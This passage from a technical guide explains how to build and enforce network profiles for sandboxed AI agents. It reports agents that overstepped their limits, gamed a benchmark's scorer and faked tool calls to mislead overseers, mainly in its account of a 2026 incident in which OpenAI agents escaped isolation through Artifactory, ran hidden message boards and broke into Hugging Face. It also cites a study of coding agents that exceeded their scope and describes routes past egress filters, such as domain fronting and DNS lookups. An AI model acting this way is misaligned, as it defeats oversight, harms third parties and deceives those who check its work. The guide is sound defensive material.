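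For agents, the simplest equivalent is a proxy that records traffic without refusing any. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, describes one for agents' sandboxes. In audit mode, the proxy logs every request that a draft policy would have denied but lets it through. The team can then see what the draft would break before enforcing it. Because the proxy blocks nothing in this mode, it makes sense to give the agent test data and credentials that would be worthless to a thief.

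Other systems learn from the agent's tool calls. *AgentGuardian* (Abaev, Klimov et al., 2026) records an agent during a staging period of normal use. From the traces it builds a graph in which one tool may follow another only if it did so in at least one recorded run. It also generalises the tools' inputs. If the agent emailed several colleagues, the policy may permit any address at the company's domain, because listing every colleague is impractical. Each generalisation is a guess about what the observed cases have in common, and someone should check it. Generalising from `files.pythonhosted.org` to all of `pythonhosted.org` would admit hosts that nobody had observed or considered.

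### How much observation is enough

Suppose a team has settled its list of destinations and then runs the agent n more times, and no run contacts anything new. Let p be the chance that a run contacts a destination outside the list. If the runs are independent, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

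Sixty clean runs therefore give an upper bound of about 5% on the share of runs that contact an unlisted destination, and 300 give about 1%. A company that runs its agent 500 times a day could still see five such runs a day after 300 clean tests. The team also has to choose the number of test runs beforehand. If it keeps testing until it gets 60 clean runs in a row, it will eventually get them by luck even with a poor list, and the bound no longer holds.

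When new destinations are still appearing in a log, the Good–Turing estimate approximates the chance that the next connection will go somewhere unseen. It divides the number of destinations that appear exactly once by the total number of connections. With 12 such destinations in 2,000 connections, the chance is about 12/2,000, or 0.6%. The reasoning is to treat a connection picked at random from the log as if it were the next to arrive. Its destination would be new only if no other connection in the log went there, which is true of 12 of the 2,000.

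A 0.6% chance per connection adds up over a run. If each run makes 50 independent connections, the chance that it reaches at least one unseen destination is 1 − 0.994⁵⁰, or about 26%. In practice, connections in a run are far from independent. An agent that needs an unusual package may contact the package's host five times in a minute, and that host then doesn't count as seen once, even though only one run needed it. Counting runs instead of connections is safer. If the 2,000 connections came from 40 runs, and two of those runs contacted a host that no other run did, the same reasoning gives a 2/40, or 5%, chance that the next run will contact something new.

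Rare connections are the main difficulty. Lotto and colleagues model a device with 23 kinds of communication and an observer who never makes a mistake. If the observer has a 95% chance of seeing each kind during the recording, the chance of seeing all 23 is 0.95²³, or about 31%. If one kind is ten times rarer than the others, the chance of a complete profile falls to about 8% by their formula (the paper misprints 0.0838 as 0.838), but the observer would still see 92% of the kinds on average. A profile can therefore look nearly finished when it is very likely incomplete. The missing connection is likely to be one that the system makes only when something else has failed, such as a switch to a backup server.

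All of these calculations assume that future runs resemble past ones. But an agent's work can change, for instance when customers start reporting bugs in a component written in another language, which has its own package registry. If the vendor updates the model or a package acquires a new dependency, the counting has to start again. Blocking can also change what an agent does. A run under a log-only proxy does not show what the agent will try after a refusal, and some controls respond to a refused action with a message that encourages the agent to try another way. Finally, an attacker can choose a host that no run has ever contacted. Clean runs sample only ordinary work, so no number of them bounds the chance of this.

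### Observed traffic is not the same as legitimate traffic

Even a complete log would not be a profile, because it would contain traffic that nobody should permit. Lotto and colleagues point out that if an attacker already controls a device while someone is recording its traffic, the malicious traffic becomes part of the profile. Abaev and colleagues assume that nothing misleading happens during their staging period. As a safeguard, they suggest having the IT team review rare inputs or having the software discard anything below a minimum frequency. A frequency threshold would remove a one-off attack, but also the rare legitimate connections that observation already tends to miss.

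Frequency is an even worse guide when the agent itself is the source of the unwanted behaviour. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often coding agents go beyond a harmless request with no attacker involved, using about 7,500 runs across 500 scenarios, four agent products and six models. Every scenario could be completed within its authorised scope. In one, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder containing two junk files, two project files and a backup with the only copy of some production credentials. A cautious agent would delete the junk and ask about the rest, but Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, deleted all five files.

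Qu and colleagues also tested how much agents depend on being told their limits. They ran 76 scenarios with and without a statement of what the user had authorised, keeping the rest of the prompt identical. Removing the statement raised the rate of out-of-scope behaviour from 0% to 17.1% for Claude Code running the GLM-4.6 model, from 3.9% to 15.8% with Sonnet 4.6, and from 3.9% to 21.1% with a third model.

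The size of this effect is uncertain. The 76 scenarios were hand-picked. When Qu and colleagues varied other features at random across the 500 scenarios, the difference for GLM-4.6 shrank from 17.1 percentage points to 2.6. Without the statement, one of the rates was 21.1% with one random seed and 6.6% with another. The choice of agent software mattered more consistently. Sonnet 4.6 went out of scope in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code with the permission gate off, but in 1.1% in OpenHands, which stops to ask before continuing.

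Across all the combinations, the average rate was 10.8%. A log of 100 such runs would therefore include about 11 in which the agent did something it had no authority to do, and software that learned from the log would treat those actions as normal. The rate is probably lower in real work, since the scenarios contain deliberate temptations. Much of the behaviour in the study involved files, so it is only indirect evidence about network traffic, but the same thing could easily happen with connections. For example, an agent might routinely upload error logs to a public text-sharing site to make them easier to read. No attacker would be involved, and a frequency threshold would miss the uploads because they are frequent and regular.

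According to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, the result suggests that agents respond to a sentence declaring the scope and do not work out the limits from the task. If so, the company can also put the profile's main limits in the agent's instructions. This takes almost no effort and may prevent some overreach, although it won't stop an agent that ignores them.

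Someone therefore has to compare the log with the agent's purpose. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) offers labels that would suit this job, although they are meant for actions in general. The labels are the core of what the user requested, side effects that the request made necessary, and expansions of scope. A vague request such as "fix the build" gives the agent more latitude than "fix this test", and an expansion that the user approved doesn't count against it. In the bug-fixing agent's log, a download from the Python registry would be a necessary side effect, and an upload to a text-sharing site would be an expansion. The reviewer needs at least a rough statement of what the agent is for before the log is of much use, which is a good reason to write down expectations early.

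### Profiles derived from code

Source code can reveal connections that never occur during observation. Lotto and colleagues built AutoMUD, a tool that reads a device's source code and produces a MUD file. It picks out the code that seems to deal with networking and splits it into pieces, which a language model searches for protocols, ports and signs of whether the device opens connections or waits for them. The model can suggest that a number is a port, but fixed rules must extract the value itself from the code. Only findings that pass further fixed checks become permissions. AutoMUD keeps the others in a separate file with the reason for each exclusion.

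Lotto and colleagues tested the tool on parts of a Linux kernel combined with curl, wget and OpenSSH, three common networking programs. It found all 31 networking symbols on their reference list and grouped the results into the correct 23 kinds of communication. It then generated the expected 92 rules, one for each combination of kind, direction and Internet Protocol version. A run took nearly ten hours on average and used about 60 million tokens.

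The perfect score comes from a single small benchmark, for which Lotto and colleagues wrote the reference answers themselves. They say they did so independently of the tool, but also that during their initial investigation it led them to proxy features in OpenSSH that their own first analysis had missed. This makes the score a little less convincing as a test, but it is a good argument for reading code by machine.

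The rules that AutoMUD produced describe protocols, ports and directions. The code of a program like curl can't reveal more than that, since curl downloads from whatever address the user gives it. Similarly, an agent's code reveals the fixed channels, including ones that the harness uses only after an error, but not the destinations determined during a run.

Tool servers are more promising, because many of them do one job. Bühler and colleagues generated manifests for all 296 MCP servers from their code and documentation. One model wrote five drafts for each server, and a stronger model merged them. Bühler and colleagues sent manifests to the developers of 96 servers. Of these, 17 accepted the manifest, 4 rejected it, 4 were still discussing it and about 71 did not reply. The paper's headline figure, that 80.9% of the manifests were correct, is based on only the 17 acceptances and 4 rejections.

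In a second, more thorough check, two of the researchers wrote manifests by hand for 48 servers, which took each of them eight hours. The generated manifests matched theirs on 787 of 816 decisions (96.4%) about whether a server needed a capability. Many of those decisions must have been easy, since hardly any server needs a camera or Bluetooth. Of the 29 disagreements, 23 were capabilities that the generated manifest had left out. Neither check covered the hosts that a server contacts, so the study shows that models can identify the kinds of access a tool needs, but not whether they can list the destinations that a firewall requires.

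### Profiles written for each task

So far the profile has covered everything an agent might do. A narrower alternative is to write one for each task, since an agent summarising email doesn't need the permissions it would use to book a flight. In *Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025), a language model writes the policy from the user's request, before the agent has read anything an attacker could have planted. The policy is a set of rules about tools and their arguments, and ordinary software checks every tool call against it.

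In their example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The first policy permits only a search for that email. The list turns out to include posting a summary of recent emails to the user's Slack account, so the model proposes adding the tools for that. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the model proposes allowing messages only to that name. One of the recent emails contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, which would require another permission.

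Progent treats these updates differently depending on whether they add permissions. A program called a solver checks whether the old policy already allowed every tool call that the new one allows. If so, the update is a narrowing and takes effect at once, as with the restriction to one Slack name. Otherwise it is an expansion and needs approval, as with the Slack tool itself and the permission to forward email. The solver cannot distinguish a legitimate expansion from a malicious one, but it guarantees that no expansion takes effect unnoticed.

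On AgentDojo, a standard test of prompt injection, attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without a defence. The first policy, which the model wrote using only the user's request, reduced this to 2.5% on its own. Allowing updates to the policy reduced it to 1.0%, even when every expansion was approved automatically, and human review of the policies reduced it to zero. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so a reviewer would have had little to do. Nearly all of the benefit came from the first policy. This is some of the best evidence that stating expectations in advance is useful, although here a model wrote them seconds before the work began.

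However, Progent's rules apply to tool calls, so a rule that allows the bug-fixing agent to install a package does not restrict which hosts the installation contacts. The tools in AgentDojo also have clearly labelled arguments, such as the recipient of a message, whereas a shell command can be almost anything. Such a per-task policy can supply the purpose and operation in a network profile, but the hosts must come from another source.

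*Beyond Static Sandboxing* (2026) combines the per-task idea with observation. Its software learns from an agent's audit log which of 17 tools to offer for each of six types of task. The training rewards success and penalises offering unneeded tools, with a much heavier penalty for attempts at unsafe actions. This software too selects tools rather than destinations.

Even a well-known host may be acceptable for one task and not for another. *Avalon-M1* warns that a policy "has to be written against the task, not just the host", because package registries can give the agent a way to get the answer. An agent asked to fix a bug in a public library, for example, could download the corrected version from the registry. The same system uses one policy while it sets up the sandbox and switches to another before the agent's first command. This would suit many agents, since installing the environment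 often requires far more access than the work itself.

### Mistakes in writing a profile

Even experts make mistakes. In the MUD standard's own sample file, the light bulb may contact `test.example.com`, but the paragraph that explains the file gives the host as `service.bms.example.com`. Elsewhere, in an example of matching a manufacturer's name, the standard spells the name "flobbidy" in the rule and "flobbity" in the explanation. These errors are harmless in a document, but in a working profile the first would cut the bulb off from its service, and a misspelt hostname could give access to whoever registers the misspelt domain.

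Software that checks the format of a profile won't find such errors. Lotto and colleagues demonstrated this by corrupting AutoMUD's results in five ways. In one case, they had the tool treat the number 2, which OpenSSH uses internally to label a type of channel, as a network port. The resulting file had four extra rules and passed every structural check. They then gave the file to a separate language model, along with AutoMUD's record of the evidence for each rule, without revealing what they had changed. It found all five errors and the 24 rules that resulted from them. The test covered only five errors, and the record always contained the evidence that contradicted them. Still, the experiment is a good reason to note the source of every entry beside it, such as a vendor's page, a log or a line of code.

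When a profile permits too little, the agent usually fails, somebody complains, and the team adds the missing host. Excessive permissions produce no symptoms until someone exploits them, so a profile that the team changes only in response to complaints will grow steadily wider. Bühler and colleagues found a few excessive permissions only because developers read the manifests. One developer pointed out that a server needed only certain environment variables, not all of them. Another said that a server with permission to read files never read any.

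Per-task policies move some of this work to the user, who can also get it wrong. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that a vague request may produce a policy that is too broad, and that users may approve expansions they should refuse. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) argues that Progent's guarantees depend on policies being correct and complete, and that writing them by hand is error-prone. It adds that malicious text in a tool's output might lead the update mechanism to loosen the rules. The solver's check guards against this only if whoever approves expansions is paying attention.

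Comparing the sources with one another catches many of the remaining mistakes, because they fail in different ways. Where they disagree, the kind of disagreement suggests what to do:

| Declared | Observed | In the code | Likely explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Yes | A rare function, such as a backup server | Trigger it in a test, then keep the entry |
| Yes | No | No | An outdated or excessive permission | Ask the owner to justify it or remove it |
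| No | Yes | Yes | Telemetry, or an omission by the maker | Turn it off or add an entry |
| No | Yes | No | Traffic from generated code, an overeager agent or an attack | Investigate before adding anything |
| No | No | Yes | A dormant feature | Disable it, or record why it remains |

A hurried team can do the most damage in the fourth row. The easiest way to silence an alert about an unfamiliar host is to add the host to the list, but then the firewall will no longer block it and the monitoring will no longer flag it. It helps to require the owner of an observed destination to write down what it is for before anyone adds it.

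## Judging what each permitted destination can reach

A correct network profile can still permit far more than it lists, because many services will contact other systems, or fetch, store or publish content, on request. In *Network policies*, the documentation for a proxy that filters the traffic of sandboxed agents, Docker warns that allowing a broad domain such as `github.com` gives an agent access to everything on it, including other users' content, and that the agent could move data out that way. Yet Docker's own sample policy for restricting an agent to package managers allows `github.com`. Docker says an agent under this policy "can't access arbitrary internet resources", which is true of the agent's own connections, but both the attacker's instructions and the stolen data can be on GitHub itself, as in Willison's example of the GitHub tool.

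### Indirect reach as a graph

An agent's indirect reach is everything that its permitted destinations can contact, fetch, store or publish on its behalf. To work it out, a team draws a graph with a point for each service, store or group of readers. An arrow runs from one point to another if the first will pass a caller's data to the second or fetch something from it at a caller's request. PyPI, the Python package registry, contacts other machines for its own maintenance, but the team leaves those connections out if a download request can't influence them.

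Let P be the set of permitted destinations. The search starts there and follows the arrows, round by round:

R₀ = P

Rₖ₊₁ = Rₖ plus every point that has an arrow from a point in Rₖ

The search stops when a round adds nothing new. Everything it has added to P is the indirect reach. A person can do this on paper for a small agent.

The bug-fixing agent's inventory lists nine outbound destinations, grouped by provider in the table below. Suppose also that GitHub runs the company's tests on its own machines whenever someone opens a pull request, a common arrangement called continuous integration.

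| Destination | What it will do for a caller, as designed | What an attacker who controlled it would gain |
|---|---|---|
| Issue tracker | Show messages to customers | Customer records, and a position inside the company's network |
| Anthropic | Run the model, and search the web if the request enables it | The source code in each request, and control of the agent's next commands |
| GitHub (two hosts) | Store and publish code for any account, and start test jobs | All the company's repositories, and the secrets that its test jobs use |
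| PyPI (two hosts) | Return files that anyone may have published | A way to run code in the container |
| Company resolver | Forward lookups to the servers of any domain | The ability to redirect traffic, and a position inside the network |
| Metadata service | Return credentials for the log bucket | Control of the machine under the container |
| Log bucket | Keep files for everyone with access | Logs from every run, and a way to plant files for their readers |

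The first round adds the customers, the people who read the logs, the developers, the web pages that Anthropic can search, GitHub's test machines, and the name servers of every domain on the internet. The second adds every host that the test machines can contact. Those machines run whatever code is in the pull request, usually with an open internet connection. An agent limited to nine destinations can therefore reach the whole public internet in two steps without exploiting a flaw in any service. The test machines' traffic does not pass through the container's firewall.

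The search also has to cover what a service would let a caller do with credentials other than the agent's. In the inventory, the agent has a token for one repository, but a malicious package could include its author's token and use it to push the source code to the author's repository at the same hostname.

The company can remove most of these arrows and still give the agent everything it needs. It can set the resolver to answer only for names in the inventory, leave Anthropic's web search off, and require a developer to approve test jobs on the agent's branches before they start. A proxy outside the container can restrict GitHub requests to one repository and attach the token itself, discarding any other token the agent sends. When the team repeats the search, it ends after one round, having reached only the developers, the log readers, and the customers who see the status message.

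A path in the graph doesn't show how much data can pass along it. If the harness could choose among four fixed status messages, each would carry at most two bits, so 20 of them would carry at most 40 bits, less than a third of a 128-bit key. A free-text comment could carry the whole key at once. Some paths will also prove impossible because a service in the middle passes on too little of what it receives, so the result is best treated as a list of paths to check.

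### Repeating the search with one service compromised

So far, the team has assumed that every service does only what its operators intended. It now drops that assumption for one service at a time, because an attacker, or the agent itself, that controls a service is no longer limited to its features. The team adds arrows from that service to every system its machine can connect to and every system its stored credentials can log in to, then repeats the search. It removes the added arrows before moving on to the next service, so nine destinations need nine searches.

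The results are most useful for services that the company runs, because it can change what those services can connect to. Suppose the issue tracker is on the same network as the customer database. An agent with permission to read bug reports could then reach the database by exploiting one flaw in the tracker. Moving the tracker to its own network segment would remove that path even if nobody finds the flaw.

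This version of the search can show that removing internet hosts from the profile would add risk. For example, a colleague might propose replacing the two PyPI hosts with an internal mirror, a server that downloads packages from the public registry and keeps copies. A mirror that behaves as designed would contact only PyPI, but a compromised one would be much more dangerous than PyPI because it has the internet connection that the container lacks, is inside the company's network, and supplies code to every other team that installs from it.

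### Classes of destination

Four classes cover most permitted destinations:

| Class | Examples | Main risk | What narrows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-purpose service | `files.pythonhosted.org`, a certificate authority | The request carries data to the operator | Permit downloads only, and limit the length of requests |
| Service where anyone can hold an account | GitHub, cloud storage, a model vendor | Data goes to a stranger's account at a permitted hostname | Permit only the company's paths and accounts |
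| Service that fetches on request | Package mirror, web search, website screenshot tool | It contacts hosts that the profile excludes | Fix the list of sources, or serve only saved copies |
| Store that other agents can read | Log bucket, package cache | One agent's data or instructions reach the others | Give each run a separate instance, or only the access it needs |

The classes overlap. A package mirror, for example, fetches on request and also keeps a cache that other agents can read. The class also depends on configuration, since a cloud storage service restricted to one bucket is much closer to a single-purpose service than the same hostname with no such restriction.

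Services open to any account holder are the hardest to restrict with a firewall alone, because the account appears in the path or the credential, and both are encrypted. Docker's proxy decrypts HTTPS traffic by default so that it can apply its rules and attach credentials for some services. It also has a bypass mode for programs that reject decryption, but Docker warns that if `github.com` is bypassed, the proxy cannot inspect what the agent accesses there.

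A service that fetches on request can reach more than its advertised purpose suggests, so the team has to check what it can connect to. A tool that takes pictures of web pages, for example, opens connections to addresses that the caller supplies and returns what it finds. *OpenAI's Agent Broke Into Hugging Face to Cheat a Benchmark* (Crosley, 2026) reports that logs from a public service for scanning suspicious links show agents using it since at least March 2026 to read pages that had blocked them.

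Giving each run its own instance of a shared store is the most reliable way to limit what agents can pass to each other through it, but this takes more time and storage because each run has to download packages that another run already has. A shared cache that a separate process fills and that agents can only read takes less of both, and it works if reading leaves no trace that other agents can see.

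### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn a software vulnerability into a working attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company had left off the filters that normally block such work to measure what the models could do.

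The agents' containers had no direct internet access. OpenAI hosted its own instance of Artifactory, JFrog's package repository, so that containers could get software packages without contacting public registries. Many workloads shared one Artifactory credential. Some could also read web content through a centrally controlled cache.

Agents had begun to use the repository for other things months earlier. The first known file an agent wrote there dates from 20 April. On 12 May, an agent that couldn't get a protein database file during a training run left a note asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, turning Artifactory into an unsanctioned message board. They could do this with the shared credential, without exploiting a software flaw. By 26 May, agents were also exploiting a flaw that made Artifactory contact the internet for them. On 26 June,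 they used a different flaw to become administrators. The service failed under their traffic on 4 July. OpenAI then rebuilt it, withdrew the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the vulnerable functions and resumed its security evaluations on 7 July.

Less than two days after the rebuilt repository came online, agents used it to reach the internet again. They also started a new message board, this time writing messages in folder names. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined this period for METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They found that agents needed only the minimal permissions for installing packages to create the folders. As they understand it, JFrog did not design Artifactory to keep users' activity separate. Agents could notice one another just from the packages that others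 had fetched into the shared cache.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the main board between 8 and 13 July, sending over 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents that were active on the board when the attack began and had been there for at least four hours, more than 90% quickly took part. Wijk and colleagues report that agents recognised the activity as out of scope but joined because they thought the board's research would be useful and were inclined to help their peers.

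Much of the activity started with tasks that may have had no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Hugging Face inferred that the agents wanted to steal the solutions, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. The agents had already found a way to generate the answers that the test required, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained them.

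On 9 July, agents took over an application for running people's code, which a customer of the cloud computing company Modal had put on the public internet, and used it as a base. The next day, an agent found 14 Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them to the board. On 11 July, agents uploaded datasets that exploited flaws in Hugging Face's data-processing software, first to obtain production credentials and then to run their own commands. They eventually ran code on 41 of its production workers, and gained administrative access in several clusters less than 13 hours after reaching the first worker.

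The agents controlled the compromised workers through a public Hugging Face dataset. Every five seconds, each worker fetched new commands from it and uploaded the results. This traffic went from Hugging Face's machines to its own public service, so a search for unfamiliar hostnames would not have found it. The agents also used a third party's account on another storage platform, and combined a public site for testing web requests with a screenshot service to contact hosts indirectly. Together, these services cover three of the four classes above.

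On 27 July, Hugging Face published *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, a reconstruction covering about 17,600 actions. Schneier (2026) reproduces its summary in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets apparently connected to ExploitGym or a related benchmark.

Wijk and colleagues also found that agents had learned to fake tool calls, so that the transcript recorded one command while another ran. About 7% of some 1,300 transcripts contained at least one fake, all of them apparently small tests. The investigators may have missed some fakes, because they spent six days at OpenAI, concentrated on 7 to 13 July, and relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts. Even a few fakes are a good reason to record network traffic somewhere that the agent can't alter.

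### What network restrictions stopped

Some of Hugging Face's restrictions worked. SOC Prime's *Hugging Face Breach* reports that the agents failed to connect to the company's main production database, which accepted connections only from listed addresses and over private links. They did get into the dataset service's smaller internal database, which, according to Crosley, had a static password.

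Another restriction worked as intended but did not stop the attack. Hugging Face's data-processing software refused to fetch datasets from addresses outside the platform. According to Anzenna, a security vendor, the agents then switched to two methods that did not require such a fetch, so the rule never applied. Anzenna also notes that the compromised machines' cloud role blocked every attempted change, so the agents learned the layout of the cloud account but gained no control over it.

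A third restriction limited which networks could reach Hugging Face's code repositories. The agents got past it by finding a key for the company's virtual private network (VPN) and using it to enrol a machine of their own. Tailscale (2026), which makes the VPN, found no flaw in its product. In the graph, the enrolled machine was inside the network that could reach the repositories. The agents downloaded four private repositories and opened a draft pull request in one of them. The pull request started a test job that contacted the network. The bug-fixing agent's graph contains the same route through continuous integration.

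### When each company understood the event

OpenAI had several chances to recognise the problem before its agents reached Hugging Face. The dates in the table come from OpenAI's report and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date | OpenAI | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team sees message board activity and forbidden internet access | |
| 27 June | Responders trace a scan of the internal network to an ExploitGym run that is using Artifactory as a message board; on-call staff advise that the run need not stop | |
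| 5 July | Responders find that someone has administrator control of Artifactory and take it offline | |
| 13 July | | Cuts off the intruder |
| 16 July | | Discloses an attack by AI agents running on an unknown model |
| 17 July | Asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack affected OpenAI's data | |
| 19 July | Investigates a new alert and begins to stop ExploitGym runs | |
| 20 July | Finds Hugging Face credentials in files that its agents had stored | Confirms that it has already replaced two of them |
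| 21 July | Discloses its agents' involvement | |

Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates OpenAI's first enquiry a day earlier, to 16 July. On either date, OpenAI was asking the victim about an attack by OpenAI's own agents. The alert that led OpenAI to stop the runs came 54 days after the first sighting of the message board.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion by using language models to sort through security alerts, and could reconstruct much of it within hours. It couldn't tell who was responsible because the traffic came from short-lived machines and public services. Hugging Face and OpenAI made the connection only when they compared credentials, and Hugging Face then confirmed that OpenAI's Artifactory hostname had appeared in its investigation. A developer that records which outside systems its agents contact can search that record as soon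 as another company reports an attack.

### The controls OpenAI adopted

OpenAI first blocked the research containers' access to Artifactory, then removed the product from that environment. It is restricting outbound connections across its research clusters to a tightly controlled set of approved destinations, and limiting alternative routes through shared services, cloud infrastructure and private links. High-risk workloads are not allowed direct or "transitive" internet access, OpenAI's term for the indirect access that a graph search would find. They may use only a service that provides cached internet content, and only when a specific workflow needs it.

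These workloads now run inside two independent layers of network isolation, one at the sandbox and one at the cluster, and untrusted code must run in virtual machines. Further controls are meant to stop a compromised service from changing its own network boundary. This was a practical concern because on 19 July agents had created public load balancers that potentially exposed part of OpenAI's internal infrastructure to the internet. OpenAI is also adding checks for intrusion, data theft and unusual volume on approved connections, because it no longer treats approval alone as evidence that a connection is safe.

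The new restrictions still left a route open. Crosley reports that on 20 September an agent in an OpenAI training run sent questions to a public chatbot through DNS lookups, which the sandbox did not filter adequately. The bug-fixing agent's graph contains the same route until the company restricts its resolver.

### Whether a threat model would have helped

Even allowing for hindsight, the case that someone should have seen the danger in the proxy is strongest for the first message board, which didn't depend on any flaw. A team that listed what Artifactory would store for a caller, and who else could read it, would have drawn a data flow from every agent to every other agent. Using STRIDE, the team would also have considered repudiation, because the agents shared a credential and couldn't be told apart by it in the logs. The July board is a harder case, because agents needed little more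 than the ability to install packages to make it. Restricting their permissions might not have prevented it, but separate instances would have.

The internet access depended on flaws that OpenAI did not know about, and no threat model could have listed them in advance. A threat model could still have identified the proxy as a trust boundary, because the proxy accepted requests from untrusted code and was connected to the internet. Akamai's *Not the Coyote, but the Road Runner* divides the attack into seven steps, starting with exploiting the network path the agent is permitted to use. Akamai adds that none of the steps would have surprised anyone reading a security test report in 2015.

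A search with Artifactory marked as compromised would have suggested letting the proxy itself connect only to the registries it copies from. The first site that agents reached on 8 July was a public bug tracker, not a package registry. Blocking such sites at a separate firewall would have made the attack much harder even if nobody knew about the flaw, though it might not have stopped the attack. On 13 July, agents stored a malicious package in a third party's account on another platform and had Artifactory fetch it. Many registries also accept uploads from anyone, so a permitted registry could still carry attacks in and perhaps data out.

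Patching each flaw as it was found was not enough. JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026), the company's notice about the flaws that OpenAI reported, presents rapid repair as essential. OpenAI repaired its installation quickly in early July, but the agents found another way out within two days. New flaws are also appearing faster. Epoch AI (2026), a research group, counted around 1,550 high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities from notable organisations in June and 2,500 in July. These totals were about three and five times the highest monthly total before Anthropic announced its Claude Mythos Preview model. By September, the Canadian Cyber Centre's *JFrog security advisory (AV26-867)* (2026) cited reports that attackers were exploiting another flaw in Artifactory. Planners can reasonably assume that someone will eventually compromise a service that an agent can send requests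 to all day.

The main reason for doubt is that OpenAI already knew about the risk. It had designed its controls to address uncontrolled outbound traffic, prohibited destinations and poor attribution. By 5 July, its responders had direct evidence that someone else controlled the proxy, and two days later the company resumed the evaluations with the same product in the same position. A better diagram would not have helped anyone who had already seen the evidence and judged the risk tolerable. OpenAI says that leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the message board's significance at the time, and concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

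A written profile might have made a difference on 27 June, though nothing in the record can prove it. If the profile had stated that agents use Artifactory only to download packages, and that a run must stop when they use it for anything else, on-call staff would have had a rule to apply instead of having to judge how serious the behaviour was.

Most companies face a less extreme version of the problem. OpenAI's main model in the incident was an unreleased prototype trained for persistence, and it ran without the instructions and checks that customers' agents have. In later tests, OpenAI found that the production versions of those instructions and checks could reduce the tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. An attacker who controls an agent through prompt injection could still choose the same path, and the same remedies apply. The bug-fixing company can accept its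 colleague's proposal for an internal mirror if a separate firewall lets the mirror contact only PyPI's two hosts, each run gets its own instance of the mirror, and the mirror can't open connections to the rest of the company's network. Otherwise, the two PyPI entries are the safer choice.

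## Turning the profile into enforced rules

A rule can enforce only the parts of an inventory entry that the enforcement point can read. For example, entry 4 in the bug-fixing agent's inventory allows Git to clone one repository from `github.com` and push one new branch, with a token that works only for that repository. On a simple firewall, this entry becomes a rule that the container may connect to `github.com` on port 443. That rule permits the push the company wants, but it also permits a push of the company's source code to a stranger's repository.

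### What each enforcement point can check

An IP filter checks the address and port on each packet. This check is dependable because a program can't disguise where its packets are going. However, the addresses behind a large service change often, and unrelated websites may share an address. A DNS filter controls which hostnames the container can look up. It can stop data from leaking through lookups, but a program that already has an IP address can connect without one.

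A server-name filter reads the hostname that the client sends at the start of the TLS handshake. AWS's *Control which domains your AI agents can access* (2026) shows how to put such a filter, AWS Network Firewall, in front of agents on the AgentCore platform. AWS suggests adding a DNS filter, since an agent could look up a blocked domain and then connect to its address directly. A client can also send a misleading hostname. In domain fronting, a program gives a permitted hostname in the handshake and a different one in the encrypted request, and a hosting network that serves both sites delivers the request to the second. Docker warns that this technique may get past its filter.

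During the handshake, a decrypting proxy presents its own certificate in place of the website's, which works because the company has configured the container to trust it. The proxy then decrypts the request, checks it, and sends it on over a second encrypted connection. Since it can read the method, path, headers and body, it can tell a download from an upload and one repository from another.

A gateway at the tool call acts before the call produces any network traffic. It reads the tool's name and the model's arguments, such as the title and text of a pull request, and may also have a record of the agent's current task. But like Progent's rules, it can't determine what a command such as "run the tests" will connect to.

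| Enforcement point | Destination | Operation | Path | Data | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IP filter | Address and port | No | No | Volume only | No |
| DNS filter | Hostname, if the program looks it up | No | No | Only what is in the hostname | No |
| Server-name filter | Hostname that the client gives | No | No | Volume only | No |
| Decrypting proxy | Hostname and address | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it examines the body | No |
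| Gateway at the tool call | Only if the arguments contain it | Yes, for the tool itself | Only if the arguments contain it | Arguments and results | Partly, if it has the task |

No enforcement point can determine the purpose of a connection from its traffic, so rules have to rely on clues. One clue is the program that opens the connection, because a package installer that contacts a package registry is probably installing packages. Another is timing. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that the cloud version of Codex, its coding agent, can use the network to install dependencies during a setup phase. The agent starts after setup, offline by default and without the secrets used there. Rules can also depend on what the agent has just read, which matters most when nobody can list its destinations in advance.

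### The bug-fixing agent's policy

OpenShell, NVIDIA's software for running agents in sandboxes, has a policy format that can express more of a profile than most. NVIDIA's *Policy Schema Reference* describes a file of named blocks, each listing endpoints and the programs ("binaries") that may use them. The bug-fixing company could write its network rules as follows. The tracker's paths, the repository and the location of the harness are invented.

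```yaml
version: 1
network_policies:
  harness:                     # entries 2, 3 and 5
    endpoints:
      - host: issues.example.com
        port: 443
        protocol: rest
        enforcement: enforce
        rules:
          - allow: { method: GET, path: "/reports/**" }
          - allow: { method: POST, path: "/reports/*/status" }
      - host: api.anthropic.com
        port: 443
        protocol: rest
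        enforcement: enforce
        rules:
          - allow: { method: POST, path: "/v1/messages" }
      - host: api.github.com
        port: 443
        protocol: rest
        enforcement: enforce
        rules:
          - allow: { method: POST, path: "/repos/example-co/shop/pulls" }
    binaries:
      - { path: /opt/agent/harness }
  git:                         # entry 4
    endpoints:
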